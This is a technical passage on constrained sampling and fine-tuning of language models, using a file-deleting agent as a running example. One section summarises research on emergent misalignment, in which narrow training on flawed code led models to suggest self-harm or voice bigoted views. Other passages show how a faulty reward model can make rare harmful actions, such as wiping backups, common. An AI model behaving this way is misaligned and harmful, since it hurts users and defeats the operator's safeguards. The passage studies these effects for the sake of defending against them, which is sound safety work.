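Removing forbidden tokens at each step takes much less computation. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version in which a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Every finished output is then valid, so none has to be discarded.

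However, masking does not give the minimum cross-entropy update. Suppose a reply begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.50, and a banned word comes next in 90% of replies that begin with A and 10% of those that begin with B. Conditioning on the absence of the banned word lowers the probability of A to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10. Masking leaves it at 0.50, because both tokens can begin a permitted reply, and removes the banned word only at the next step. The masked policy has a relative entropy of 1.20 nats to the base policy, compared with 0.69 for conditioning.

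*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between conditioning and masking with a ban on the word "malaria". Conditioning makes openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less common, because they often lead to the banned word. A mask lets the model write such openings as often as before, then forces it to finish the sentence without the word.

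The distortion can be larger when a grammar permits many more continuations of some prefixes than of others. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that generates all five-digit binary strings with equal probability, and a grammar under which a string that starts with 0 must contain only zeros. The grammar permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, half of the outputs are 00000.

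The exact correction is the look-ahead factor described earlier. For a pointwise constraint, this factor compares the probability that the reply will comply before and after adding each possible token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls the probability of complying the "survival probability". It can be calculated exactly in a few cases, which rely on properties that ordinary language models lack. Kim and colleagues mention older language models in which the next word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words, combined with simple rules about which words may appear. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an exact method for models that predict many tokens at once and treat those predictions as independent.

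Developers can also train a network with the mask on, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does, using rewards for complete outputs and a KL penalty towards the original model. The network can then learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor endings under the mask, but its target depends on the reward and is no longer the base policy conditioned on the constraint.

### Why fine-tuning cannot remove an output

Kim and colleagues also examine whether training could make checks during sampling unnecessary. Because a softmax never gives a token zero probability, fine-tuning can make a forbidden output extremely unlikely but not impossible. An agent that deletes silently once in a million replies will probably do so about ten times in ten million.

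Their Theorem 1 shows that if P ≠ NP, no model that computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time can match certain target distributions. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no efficient method can find. "Polynomial time" means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, a condition that standard language models meet.

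The proof uses logical puzzles in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Checking a proposed answer is easy, but if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time method can determine for every puzzle whether an answer exists.

1. Take a base policy that can write any puzzle followed by any proposed answer, right or wrong.
2. Let the constraint accept a text only if the answer solves the puzzle. The target distribution then gives positive probability to a puzzle as an opening only if the puzzle has a solution.
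3. Suppose that some polynomial-time model generated exactly this target. To find out whether a puzzle has a solution, we could give the model the puzzle and multiply its probabilities for the tokens one by one.
4. A positive product would mean that a solution exists, and a product of zero would mean that none does. This would be a polynomial-time method for a problem that has none if P ≠ NP.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some combination of base policy and constraint is difficult, but an operator can't use it to determine whether "never delete silently" is difficult. It also doesn't rule out a close approximation, since a model that occasionally writes a wrong answer could still have nearly the right distribution. Rejection sampling can even sample exactly from the target in the proof without computing the target's next-token probabilities, though it may need a huge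 number of draws.

The softmax argument is simpler and matters more in practice, because it applies to every prohibition. Kim and colleagues conclude that an operator who needs a guarantee should combine training with a check during sampling.

### Filtering a trained network

Their method, GUARD, trains a network to approximate the target and then applies rejection sampling to the network instead of the base policy. Let q be the target, π the trained network, π′ the distribution of the outputs that pass the filter, and A the acceptance rate, which is the probability that an output from π complies. Theorem 2 states that

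KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π′) − log A.

Kim and colleagues write g, a′ and g′ for q, π and π′. The left side measures how far the network is from the target before filtering. On the right, KL(q‖π′) is the distortion that remains in the filtered outputs, and −log A measures how much sampling the filtering requires, since it takes 1/A draws on average to get a permitted output. The equation is a case of the Pythagorean identity. It holds because filtering multiplies the probability of every permitted output by 1/A.

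Suppose the operator forbids silent deletion, and the target policy q is to ask with probability 0.20, log with 0.60 and refuse with 0.20. The trained network's policy π is to ask with probability 0.25, log with 0.50, refuse with 0.20 and delete silently with 0.05. KL(q‖π) is 0.065 nats. Filtering accepts a fraction A = 0.95 of replies, so −log A is 0.051 nats, and the remaining distortion is 0.013 nats. The filtered agent never deletes silently, but it asks in 26% of replies instead of the target 20%.

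Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing KL(q‖π) lowers the upper bound on both the distortion and the sampling effort, though it may not reduce both. With the untrained base policy, the distortion is zero and the divergence consists entirely of sampling effort. Training gives up some exactness to reduce the number of draws.

In the first experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". The base model did so about once in 435 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning on its compliant texts made slow progress because 800,000 samples contain only about 1,840 of them. Distributional policy gradient did better because the model produced more compliant texts to learn from as it improved. Kim and colleagues got the best results with a warm start. They prompted the model to use the word and fine-tuned it on the outputs that complied, then continued with distributional policy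 gradient.

The acceptance rate rose about 180-fold, from 0.0023 to 0.416, with a remaining distortion of 0.633 nats. Kim and colleagues call this distortion minimal, which seems generous, since it exceeds the 0.511 nats of the update that makes the file agent ask in 50% of replies instead of 10%. The improvement over the base model is still large, since the sum of the distortion and the negative log of the acceptance rate fell from 6.07 nats to 1.51.

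Prompting alone also gave a high acceptance rate, but with far more distortion. The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the start of generic sentences. Its filtered texts were also more repetitive, with a word-pair overlap between texts of 0.438, compared with 0.342 for the trained network and 0.315 for exact samples from the target.

Kim and colleagues also tried a simple rule that inserted "amazing" as the last token whenever the word had not yet appeared. Every text then contained the word, but KL(q‖s) for this sampler s was 6.06 nats, almost the same as for the unmodified base model. The rule adds the word to the end of texts that were not leading up to it, without making natural uses of the word more common.

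In the second experiment, a small GPT-2 model already trained on short stories had to continue five unhappy story openings so that a classifier gave the last sentence a positive score above 0.98. The acceptance rate rose about 60-fold, from 0.005 to 0.306. Word-pair overlap was 0.753 for the trained network, 0.744 for the target and 0.827 for prompting, which often made the story turn cheerful too early.

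Additional sampling can reduce the distortion. One test started from a poorer network, with a distortion of about 2 nats. A modified rejection sampler halved a rough measure of the divergence using 1.36 times the computation, but cutting it to a tenth took almost 10 times as much. The measure compared only where "amazing" appeared in the text, so it could miss other differences.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

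Rejection sampling usually discovers a problem only after the model has finished the text. *Sequential Monte Carlo* generates many partial texts, called particles, in parallel and moves computation towards the promising ones. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use these steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the masked policy.
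2. Multiply its weight by the share of the base policy's next-token probability that the mask left in place. Adjust the weight for any slower check, such as running the unfinished program.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then make the weights equal.

In the example with tokens A and B, about 50 of 100 particles begin with each token. The mask then leaves 10% of the probability after A and 90% after B. Resampling in proportion to these shares gives about 10 particles that begin with A and 90 that begin with B, matching the conditional distribution.

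This works well when violations appear soon. If the banned word usually came 50 tokens later, the software would spend many steps extending particles that would eventually break the constraint, and the few that didn't might all share the same beginning. A *twist function* helps by estimating, for each partial text, how well its continuations will satisfy the constraint. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that with an exact twist function, which is the look-ahead factor, every sample would follow the target. With an approximate one, the method still converges to the target as the number of particles grows, but it may need many more of them. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that designers can write these estimates by hand, for example by rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of the required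 construction. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) estimates them during generation, without extra training.

A network can also learn the twist function. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) uses a training rule that raises the estimated twist for partial texts from the target distribution and lowers it for those that the current estimate makes more likely. These changes cancel when the two kinds of text have the same distribution.

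Learning is difficult when the target is rare, because the network sees few good examples. Kim, Nam and Lee tested this with a small story model and a toxicity classifier, weighting each story by the classifier's toxicity probability raised to the tenth power. Rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories. To supply better examples, they trained the story model on the output of sequential Monte Carlo, retrained the twist function, and repeated the process. The divergence from the target to the policy that proposes new tokens fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after the first round and 7.02 after the second.

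According to Loula and colleagues, the number of particles needed for a good approximation without resampling grows exponentially with this divergence. At 7 nats, it would be on the order of 1,000. Resampling can reduce the number considerably. In three of their four tasks, sequential Monte Carlo with one tenth as many particles did at least as well as weighting completed texts.

Correcting the masking distortion helped in some tasks but not others. When a model translated questions into database queries, its accuracy was 53.1% without constraints and 55.9% with a mask. Correcting the mask's distortion with weights raised accuracy to 59.7%, and the full method, with 10 particles and a check on column names, reached 62.0%. In a task about inferring an agent's goal, correcting the distortion made no significant difference, but the full method raised accuracy from 8.6% with a mask to 41.9%,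 mainly because it could simulate a plan and check the result. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may introduce less bias in such tasks than in ordinary prose.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-aligned decoding* methods sample from a model's distribution conditioned on a grammar, which plain masking does not do. Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed the first, ASAp, in 2024. It records invalid beginnings and uses them to improve its estimates of the look-ahead factor. The estimates converge to the right values, but this can take thousands of samples. In the SQLite task of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target distribution than samples from a plain mask.

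Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a valid text from the masked policy and revise it repeatedly, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the software keeps part of the text, regenerates the rest under the mask, and accepts or rejects the new version. It decides by comparing how likely each version is under the base policy with how likely the masked policy is to propose it. The normalising constant Z cancels, so the software does not need to compute it.

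In the example with A and B, suppose the software regenerates the whole reply at each step. It always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts one from B to A only one time in nine. The probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.28 after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.107 after five, and approaches 0.10. Every intermediate text is valid, so the operator can stop at any time and accept some distortion.

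On one set of program-synthesis problems, ten such steps brought the samples about five times closer to the target than masking did, by an approximate measure of relative entropy. The experiments also used the generated SQLite files to look for software bugs. Files from the best variant exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. The variant closest to the target did not cover the most branches, so closeness to the base model's distribution did not fully determine usefulness. All the experiments used the same language model.

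Convergence depends on the details of the sampler. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that several earlier samplers, which used gradients to propose changes to a text, do not converge to their stated targets however long they run.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS; Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps rejection sampling exact while rejecting fewer draws. CARS draws a text and uses the parser to find which next tokens would have been invalid at every position. It stores these invalid continuations and removes their probability from future draws. In the example with A and B, one draw that begins with A is enough to find the banned continuation, which has a total probability of 0.45. Removing it raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 91%. Unlike a mask, CARS also lowers the probability of A itself,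 and it still rejects any invalid text it draws, so the accepted outputs follow the target exactly from the first sample.

CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid XML files, while ordinary rejection sampling failed to produce 100 within 2,000. For chemical formulas, CARS needed 183 draws instead of 793. On database queries, it averaged 1.11 draws per query and was 57.8% accurate, compared with 52.5% for masking.

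The savings disappear when the parser cannot detect early that an output will violate the constraint. If a text must contain a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of an enormous number of possible beginnings. The wording of a constraint can also affect how early the software detects a violation. If an agent must log a deletion before making it, the software can reject a reply as soon as an unlogged delete command appears. If the agent may log the deletion afterwards, the software can reject the reply only when it ends without a log entry.

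### Choosing a method

| Method | Follows the target | Cost per output | Suitable constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection from the base policy | Exactly | 1/Z draws | Any test of a complete output |
| Masking | No | About one draw | Rules that software can check at every token |
| Rejection from a trained network | Approximately | 1/A draws, after training | Any test of a complete output |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | In the limit of many particles | Many partial texts | Tests and graded scores, preferably informative early |
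| Markov chain Monte Carlo with a mask | In the limit of many steps | One regeneration per step | Mainly grammars |
| CARS | Exactly | Fewer draws as dead ends accumulate | Rules that partial texts can break |

A yes-or-no filter is unsuitable for a distributional constraint. If an operator wants the file agent to ask half the time, filtering for replies in which it asks would make it ask every time. The sampler has to use the tilted weights, exp(λ·φ), with multipliers estimated beforehand. Rejection sampling can do this by accepting each output with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. In the file example, the software accepts every reply in which the agent asks and one in nine of the others, like the imaginary inspector described earlier. This takes an average of five draws per accepted reply.

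Methods that choose among a limited number of samples get the proportion slightly wrong. Suppose the software draws 10 replies from the base policy, gives a weight of 9 to those that ask and 1 to the rest, and picks one reply in proportion to weight. About a third of the time, none of the 10 asks, so the agent asks in only 38% of cases. With 100 replies, the rate rises to 49%.

The correction takes far fewer draws with a trained network. If training has already raised the rate of asking to 41%, the software can bring it to 50% by accepting every reply that asks and 69% of the others, which takes an average of 1.2 draws per accepted reply.

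## Effects on prompts and behaviour that no constraint covers

Training an agent to ask before deleting files may also change how it responds to requests unrelated to deletion. The exact update would not change those responses, because when the operator solves for each prompt separately, the closest permitted policy for a prompt with no constraint is the base policy, which has zero relative entropy to itself.

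### Shared weights

A network does not store a separate distribution for each prompt. It computes all its replies with the same weights, so training on one prompt can change its replies to others. Suppose the computer takes a small step of size ε along ∇ log π(x | c), which makes reply x to prompt c more likely. The log-probability of a reply x′ to a different prompt c′ then changes by approximately

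ε × ∇ log π(x′ | c′) · ∇ log π(x | c).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, x′ becomes more likely too, and if they point in opposite directions, it becomes less likely. Its probability stays the same only if the gradients are at right angles, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

In the file example, suppose that any increase in the network's log-odds of asking before a deletion also raises its log-odds of asking before a move by half as much. The base policy asks before 10% of deletions and 2% of moves. Raising the first rate to 50% multiplies its odds by 9, which multiplies the odds of asking before a move by 3, so the agent now asks before 5.8% of moves. This side effect is harmless, but a similar link between deletion requests and dangerous requests could make the agent refuse fewer dangerous requests.

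If the program samples only deletion requests during training, two networks that reply identically to those requests get the same KL penalty, even if one of them has stopped refusing dangerous requests. The exact problem also leaves behaviour undetermined on prompts missing from the operator's list, but the operator can keep the base policy for those prompts. In a network, training on other prompts may change behaviour on them too, because the weights are shared.

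### Professions and animals outside the constraints

Smith and colleagues looked for this effect in their experiment with children's stories. They trained a single set of added weights to balance the characters' genders in eight professions, then sampled 2,048 stories for each of those professions and for six others left out of training. With CGM-relax, the imbalance fell significantly in four of the six untrained professions and grew in the other two. They report divergence from the original model only for the eight trained professions, so we cannot tell from those figures how far the model moved on the other six.

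The result may be mixed because training moved every profession in the same direction. If it doubled the odds of a female character, a profession with 30% women would rise to 46%, close to parity, but one with 70% women would rise to 82%. An operator could not tell from the results on the trained professions whether another profession had moved toward parity or away from it.

Behaviour can also drift on a prompt that training does cover. In the image experiment, which called for equal numbers of six animals, Smith and colleagues constrained lions, tigers, wolves, foxes and leopards to one sixth each. They left out cheetahs because nearly every image showed one of the six animals, so a sixth constraint would have been almost redundant. No constraint therefore required the remaining sixth of the images to show cheetahs.

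The exact update would have kept the base model's ratio of cheetahs to images of anything else, about 50 to 1, so only about 0.3% of images would have shown something else. In the trained model, about 8% did, including images of cats and dogs, which the same network produces when asked for them. The constraints did not require this change, so it came from the approximation.

### Averages over prompts

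In the example of photographs and tax records, an overall rate of 50% allowed very different rates for the two kinds of request. The base policy may already meet such a constraint. If 30% of stories about lawyers and 70% of stories about nurses have a female character, and the two prompts are equally common, the overall rate is 50%, so requiring that rate leaves the policy unchanged.

Smith and colleagues avoided this by calculating a separate loss for each of the eight professions and adding the losses together. On their scale of 1 for a female character and −1 for a male one, the average would be −0.4 for the lawyers and 0.4 for the nurses. Averaging over both professions before squaring gives a penalty of zero, while squaring each average first gives 0.16 for each profession, so correcting either one reduces the loss.

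Separate constraints usually require a larger change than a single overall constraint. For the photographs and tax records, an overall rate of 50% requires an average relative entropy of 0.60 nats, while a rate of 50% for each kind of request requires 0.77. The number of separate constraints also grows with the number of prompts, and the operator cannot list every prompt that users will write.

The exact target for a pointwise constraint has no such problem, because every reply has to comply. But a trained network may fall short, and its average compliance rate does not show on which prompts. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks with conditional DPG, which minimises the cross-entropy averaged over prompts. In one test, they required a translation model to write numbers as digits, so that "two"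 became "2" instead of "deux". Compliance rose from 0.6% to about 70%. That average could mean that the network complies 70% of the time on every sentence, or always on most sentences and never on the rest. An operator has to measure compliance on each prompt separately to tell which is true.

### Forgetting after training on one task

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of earlier abilities during new training. Korbak and colleagues tested for it by measuring qualities that their constraints did not cover, such as translation accuracy. Conditional DPG hardly reduced accuracy, measured by overlap with human translations. A network trained on a reward for compliance alone learned to append all the digits to the end of the sentence, and its accuracy collapsed. Adding a KL penalty to the reward kept the network so close to the original that compliance did not improve.

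In another test, a small code model was trained to write Python functions that compile. Conditional DPG raised the share that compiled from about 40% to 65%, while the functions' length and complexity stayed close to the original model's. Training with the reward alone led the model to write shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes, and adding the KL penalty led it to write simple, highly repetitive ones.

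These results favour training towards the minimum cross-entropy target, and they show that the network kept other qualities of its translations or code. But all the test prompts came from the same task as the training prompts, so the experiments did not test whether the network kept unrelated abilities. For example, the translation model could also summarise articles, and training on translations might have made its summaries worse.

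Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Supervised training improved performance on the new task but reduced it on the other benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task with little forgetting, although its reward measured only success and included no KL penalty.

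To find out why, they trained a small network to classify images of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an even digit, the network could name any even digit, so many different policies were completely correct. The divergence KL(p‖π) from the original network to the trained one, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖p), which the minimum cross-entropy update uses, accounted for 93%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL(p‖π) accounted for 71%.

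Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which fully correct answers would change the original digit policy least, and trained a network on them. This network forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment comes close to a direct test of the minimum cross-entropy update, because requiring every answer to be correct is a pointwise constraint, but they ran it only on the small network. They also say they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts earlier abilities.

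In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge using another model's answers, it gained 11.1 percentage points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 on the rest. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points with no average loss on the rest.

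Chen and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning without its KL penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting mainly to *on-policy data*, meaning outputs sampled from the network as it trains. Supervised training also caused little or no forgetting when the outputs were sampled from the network at the start of each pass through the data. Conditional DPG and the two CGM methods also sample from the current network, so they may have the same advantage, but neither study of forgetting on unrelated tasks tested them.

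### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can also make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that Betley and colleagues discovered this *emergent misalignment* in 2025. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer harmless requests with code containing hidden security flaws. When later asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist and sexist views. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o. Other researchers produced similar changes by training on apparently harmless data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

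This is strong evidence that training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on very different ones. It is weaker evidence about constrained updates, because Betley and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on bad examples. They did not require the smallest change that would introduce security flaws, so we cannot infer from their result how far such an update would spread.

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences, including a KL penalty, while training models on flawed code and on harmful legal, medical and security answers. The penalty was effective against broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent. But it also prevented the models from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, and models trained with it did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. The penalty may therefore have worked mainly by limiting how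 much the models learned from the examples. They measured the divergence only on the training data, so the experiment does not show what a penalty on a wider range of prompts would do.

Kaczér and colleagues also describe a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, which offers an explanation for why misalignment spreads. Learning to behave harmfully in general requires a smaller change in the weights than learning to do so on only one subject, and gives a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed the general change, but that misalignment spread after a small amount of training without the penalty. An operator who lets customers train the model further therefore cannot assume that the original penalty will still protect it.

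The table separates the studies that trained networks under constraints from those that did not.

| Study | KL term | Constraints | Behaviour tested beyond the training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (stories) | Yes, on the eight trained professions | An average for each profession | Six other professions |
| Korbak and colleagues | Included in the definition of the target | Pointwise | Other qualities of outputs on the same task |
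| Shenfeld and colleagues | No | Pointwise, in one test with a small network | Unrelated abilities |
| Chen and colleagues | In some runs | No | Unrelated abilities and safety |
| Betley and colleagues | No | No | Unrelated questions |
| Kaczér and colleagues | In some runs, on the training data | No | Unrelated questions and harmless tasks |

None of these studies trained a large language model towards a minimum cross-entropy target and then tested its unrelated abilities. We do not yet know how much such a model would forget, or whether harmful behaviour could spread in it.

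### Wider penalties and constraints that preserve behaviour

The most direct remedy is to measure the KL term on a wider set of prompts. If the operator of the file agent adds requests to move files, write e-mails and explain dangerous chemistry, training penalises changes in the agent's replies to them. This works well if the network can distinguish those requests from deletion requests. In the example where the agent asks about moves more often as it learns to ask about deletions, a network with no other weights to adjust has to compromise between changing its behaviour on deletions and preserving its behaviour on moves. A larger network can probably find weights that do both. But because the penalty is an average, a large change on a few prompts may still add little to it.

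Mixing ordinary examples into the training data has a similar effect. If the base policy writes the replies, training on them minimises KL(p‖π), so these examples act as a KL penalty on the added prompts. Kaczér and colleagues first used ready-made replies from a general dataset. A random selection gave only moderate protection against emergent misalignment and made the models' answers less coherent, so the researchers also tried replies written by the original model.

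Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by choosing the ready-made examples carefully. They selected examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals because these made other answers less coherent. The choice of prompts and replies may therefore matter as much as their number.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares other additions to the training data. When GPT-4.1 was trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, adding examples in which a model reports on itself reduced misalignment more than adding ordinary harmless examples did. It also reduced misalignment more than *inoculation prompting*, which uses an instruction during training that describes the model as a malicious assistant and removes it afterwards. The comparison did not account for the amount of added data.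 Making a third of the data self-reports increases the number of examples by 50%, while inoculation adds none. The comparison also did not test a KL term or a constraint, so it shows only that the choice of added data matters.

When the operator knows which behaviour must not change, an explicit constraint is more precise than a general penalty. For the file agent, the operator could require the refusal rate on a set of dangerous requests to stay at or above its present level. In the image experiment, a constraint on the share of images that showed none of the six animals would have pushed training towards keeping that share low. But each constraint protects only the feature it measures, on the prompts it covers. Adding constraints also makes the calculation harder, as the protein experiments showed, and a trained network may not meet all of them.

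### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It might seem that such a small addition could affect only a few prompts, but its size does not determine its reach. In the simplest case, the adapter changes one layer's output from Wh to

Wh + b(a · h),

where h is the layer's input, W its original weights, and a and b are two trained vectors. This adapter has a rank of 1, the lowest possible. It affects every prompt for which a · h is not zero, which may be nearly all of them.

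Experiments also give reasons not to rely on a small adapter to protect behaviour that no constraint covers. Smith and colleagues used an adapter of rank 32, and the gender balance still worsened in two of the professions left out. According to Kaczér and colleagues, other researchers produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. In the digit experiment, weight change correlated poorly with forgetting.

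Adapters do have the practical advantage that an engineer can switch one off to recover the base policy exactly, which makes it easy to compare the two policies on any prompt. The operator could also switch the adapter on only for deletion requests and use the base policy for everything else. This would treat unconstrained prompts as the exact update does, provided that the software identified deletion requests correctly. A misclassified request would get the wrong policy, and a long task might mix deletions with other work.

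### Checks on held-out prompts

Whatever the remedy, the operator has to test the trained network on prompts that training did not use. The file agent needs at least three groups of tests: requests to move or overwrite files, to find effects on similar tasks; programming or translation tasks, to find lost abilities; and dangerous requests, to find changes in refusals. Comparing the trained agent with the base policy on the same prompts shows which faults are new.

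Each kind of prompt needs its own result, because an agent that asks too often before moving files and too rarely before overwriting them could look normal on average. Smith and colleagues used 2,048 stories per profession, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change of 5 points with confidence. With 100 stories, the standard error would be 5 points, and the same change could easily be chance.

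The tests should also vary the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Inoculation prompting can leave misalignment that appears when the system prompt resembles the one used in training, and a test with only the default system prompt would miss it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that adding self-reports to the training data also reduced this conditional misalignment.

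If a check finds a fault, the operator can add the affected prompts to the KL term or impose a new constraint, then train again. Those prompts are then no longer held out, so the next check needs new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a sharp rise in the divergence on the training prompts may be an early sign of forgetting, so it is worth monitoring too. But Chen and colleagues found exceptions, so the other tests are still needed when that divergence is low.

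## What a small divergence from the original policy does not guarantee

Relative entropy measures how different two policies are on average, so a low value still allows a large change in the probability of a rare action. Suppose the base policy wipes a user's backups once in a million replies. A policy within 0.5 nats of it can wipe them in about 5% of replies.

### The arithmetic of rare events

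To check this figure, sort all replies into those that wipe the backups and those that don't. Let the first group have probability a under the base policy and b under the new one. Grouping outputs never increases relative entropy, so, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows for language models that solve mathematics problems,

KL(q‖p) ≥ b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

With a = 10⁻⁶ and b = 0.05, the first term is 0.54 and the second is −0.05, so the right side is 0.49 nats. A policy that changes only the total probabilities of the two groups, and keeps the ratios within each group, has exactly this relative entropy. The table gives the highest probability an event can reach under three limits.

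| Probability under the base policy | Within 0.1 nats | Within 0.5 nats | Within 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 13% | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 5.1% | 18% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 2.2% | 8% |

An event that is a thousand times rarer is only slightly better protected, because the bound depends on the logarithm of a.

### Which outputs the exact update can raise

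The exact update that makes the file agent ask half the time has a relative entropy of 0.51 nats. It multiplies the probability of every reply that asks by 5 and of every other reply by 0.56, so no event can become more than five times as likely. This update therefore cannot make wiped backups common. If the agent wipes the backups without asking, the rate of wiping falls from 1 in a million to 0.56 in a million.

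Harmful replies that share the wanted feature become more likely too. If a constraint raises requests for confirmation from 10% of replies to 50%, and one such request in 100 also asks for the user's password, replies that do both rise from 0.1% of the total to 0.5%. The increase can be much larger than fivefold. If the base policy meets a pointwise constraint once in 1,000 replies, enforcing it makes every compliant reply 1,000 times as likely, including any that are harmful in some other way. Increases for separate features can also multiply. If ten independent features each rise from 50% to 80%, a reply with all ten becomes 110 times as likely.

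Optimising for reward can make a rare event much more likely while the policy stays close to the original. Suppose the base policy wipes the backups with a probability of about one in a million, and a faulty reward model gives one point for wiping them and nothing for anything else. With β = 0.092, the KL-penalised optimum wipes them 5% of the time, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.5 nats.

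A network that only approximates the target distribution can do the same by accident. If a policy asks exactly half the time and has a relative entropy of 0.61 nats from the original policy, then by the Pythagorean identity it is 0.10 nats from the target. At that distance, it could wipe the backups in 1.1% of replies.

Distributional policy gradient keeps the opposite divergence, KL(q‖π), low, which gives even less protection. If the target q never wipes the backups and the network π wipes them with probability b, the divergence can be as low as −log(1 − b). A divergence of 0.10 nats therefore allows b to be as high as 9.5%.

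### Long sequences

Relative entropy adds up over tokens, so a small divergence per token can become a large total. The change of up to 0.01 nats per token that Smith and colleagues reported for their children's stories could amount to 2 nats over 200 tokens. An agent that diverges by 0.001 nats per token reaches 10 nats over a record of 10,000 tokens. A divergence of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 records.

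The divergence need not be spread evenly across conversations, and all of it could come from one unusual situation. If that situation arises in 1% of conversations, a divergence of 50 nats there adds only 0.5 nats to the average.

### Mistakes in the features

When a classifier computes the feature, its mistakes become part of the constraint. Suppose a classifier detects requests for confirmation in 10% of the base policy's replies, but a fifth of these are false alarms such as "Deleted. Anything else?". If the operator requires a detected rate of 50%, the update makes both real requests and false alarms five times as frequent. The agent then asks for confirmation in only 40% of replies, and the other 10% detected are false alarms. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate by having people check a sample of the detected replies, then require a detected rate of 62.5% so that the agent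 really asks in 50%.

Missed cases matter more under a prohibition. Suppose the classifier misses one silent deletion in 20. The base policy deletes silently in 50% of replies, so 2.5% of its replies are silent deletions that the classifier passes. Conditioning on the classifier's approval removes the other silent deletions, and the missed ones then make up 4.8% of the new policy's replies.

The exact update and the penalised optimum both keep the ratio of real requests to false alarms at 4 to 1 when the feature is yes-or-no. If the feature is a graded score, the share of mistakes depends on how strongly the update favours high scores.

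Suppose the scores of ordinary replies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one reply in a million is worthless but the classifier mistakenly gives it a score of 10. The table compares four ways of using the score.

| Method | Average score | Share of worthless replies | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an average of 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Require an average of 1.75 | 1.75 | 6% | 1.3 |
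| Maximise the score with a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 9.9 | 98.5% | 13.6 |
| Choose at random from the top 10% of replies | 1.75 | 0.001% | 2.3 |

A fixed level limits how far the policy exploits the classifier's mistakes, because the multiplier grows no larger than the level requires. A penalty with β = 1.07 would give the same policy as the first row. A fixed level does not limit this exploitation if honest replies cannot reach it. Here, an average of 5 would have to come largely from the worthless reply.

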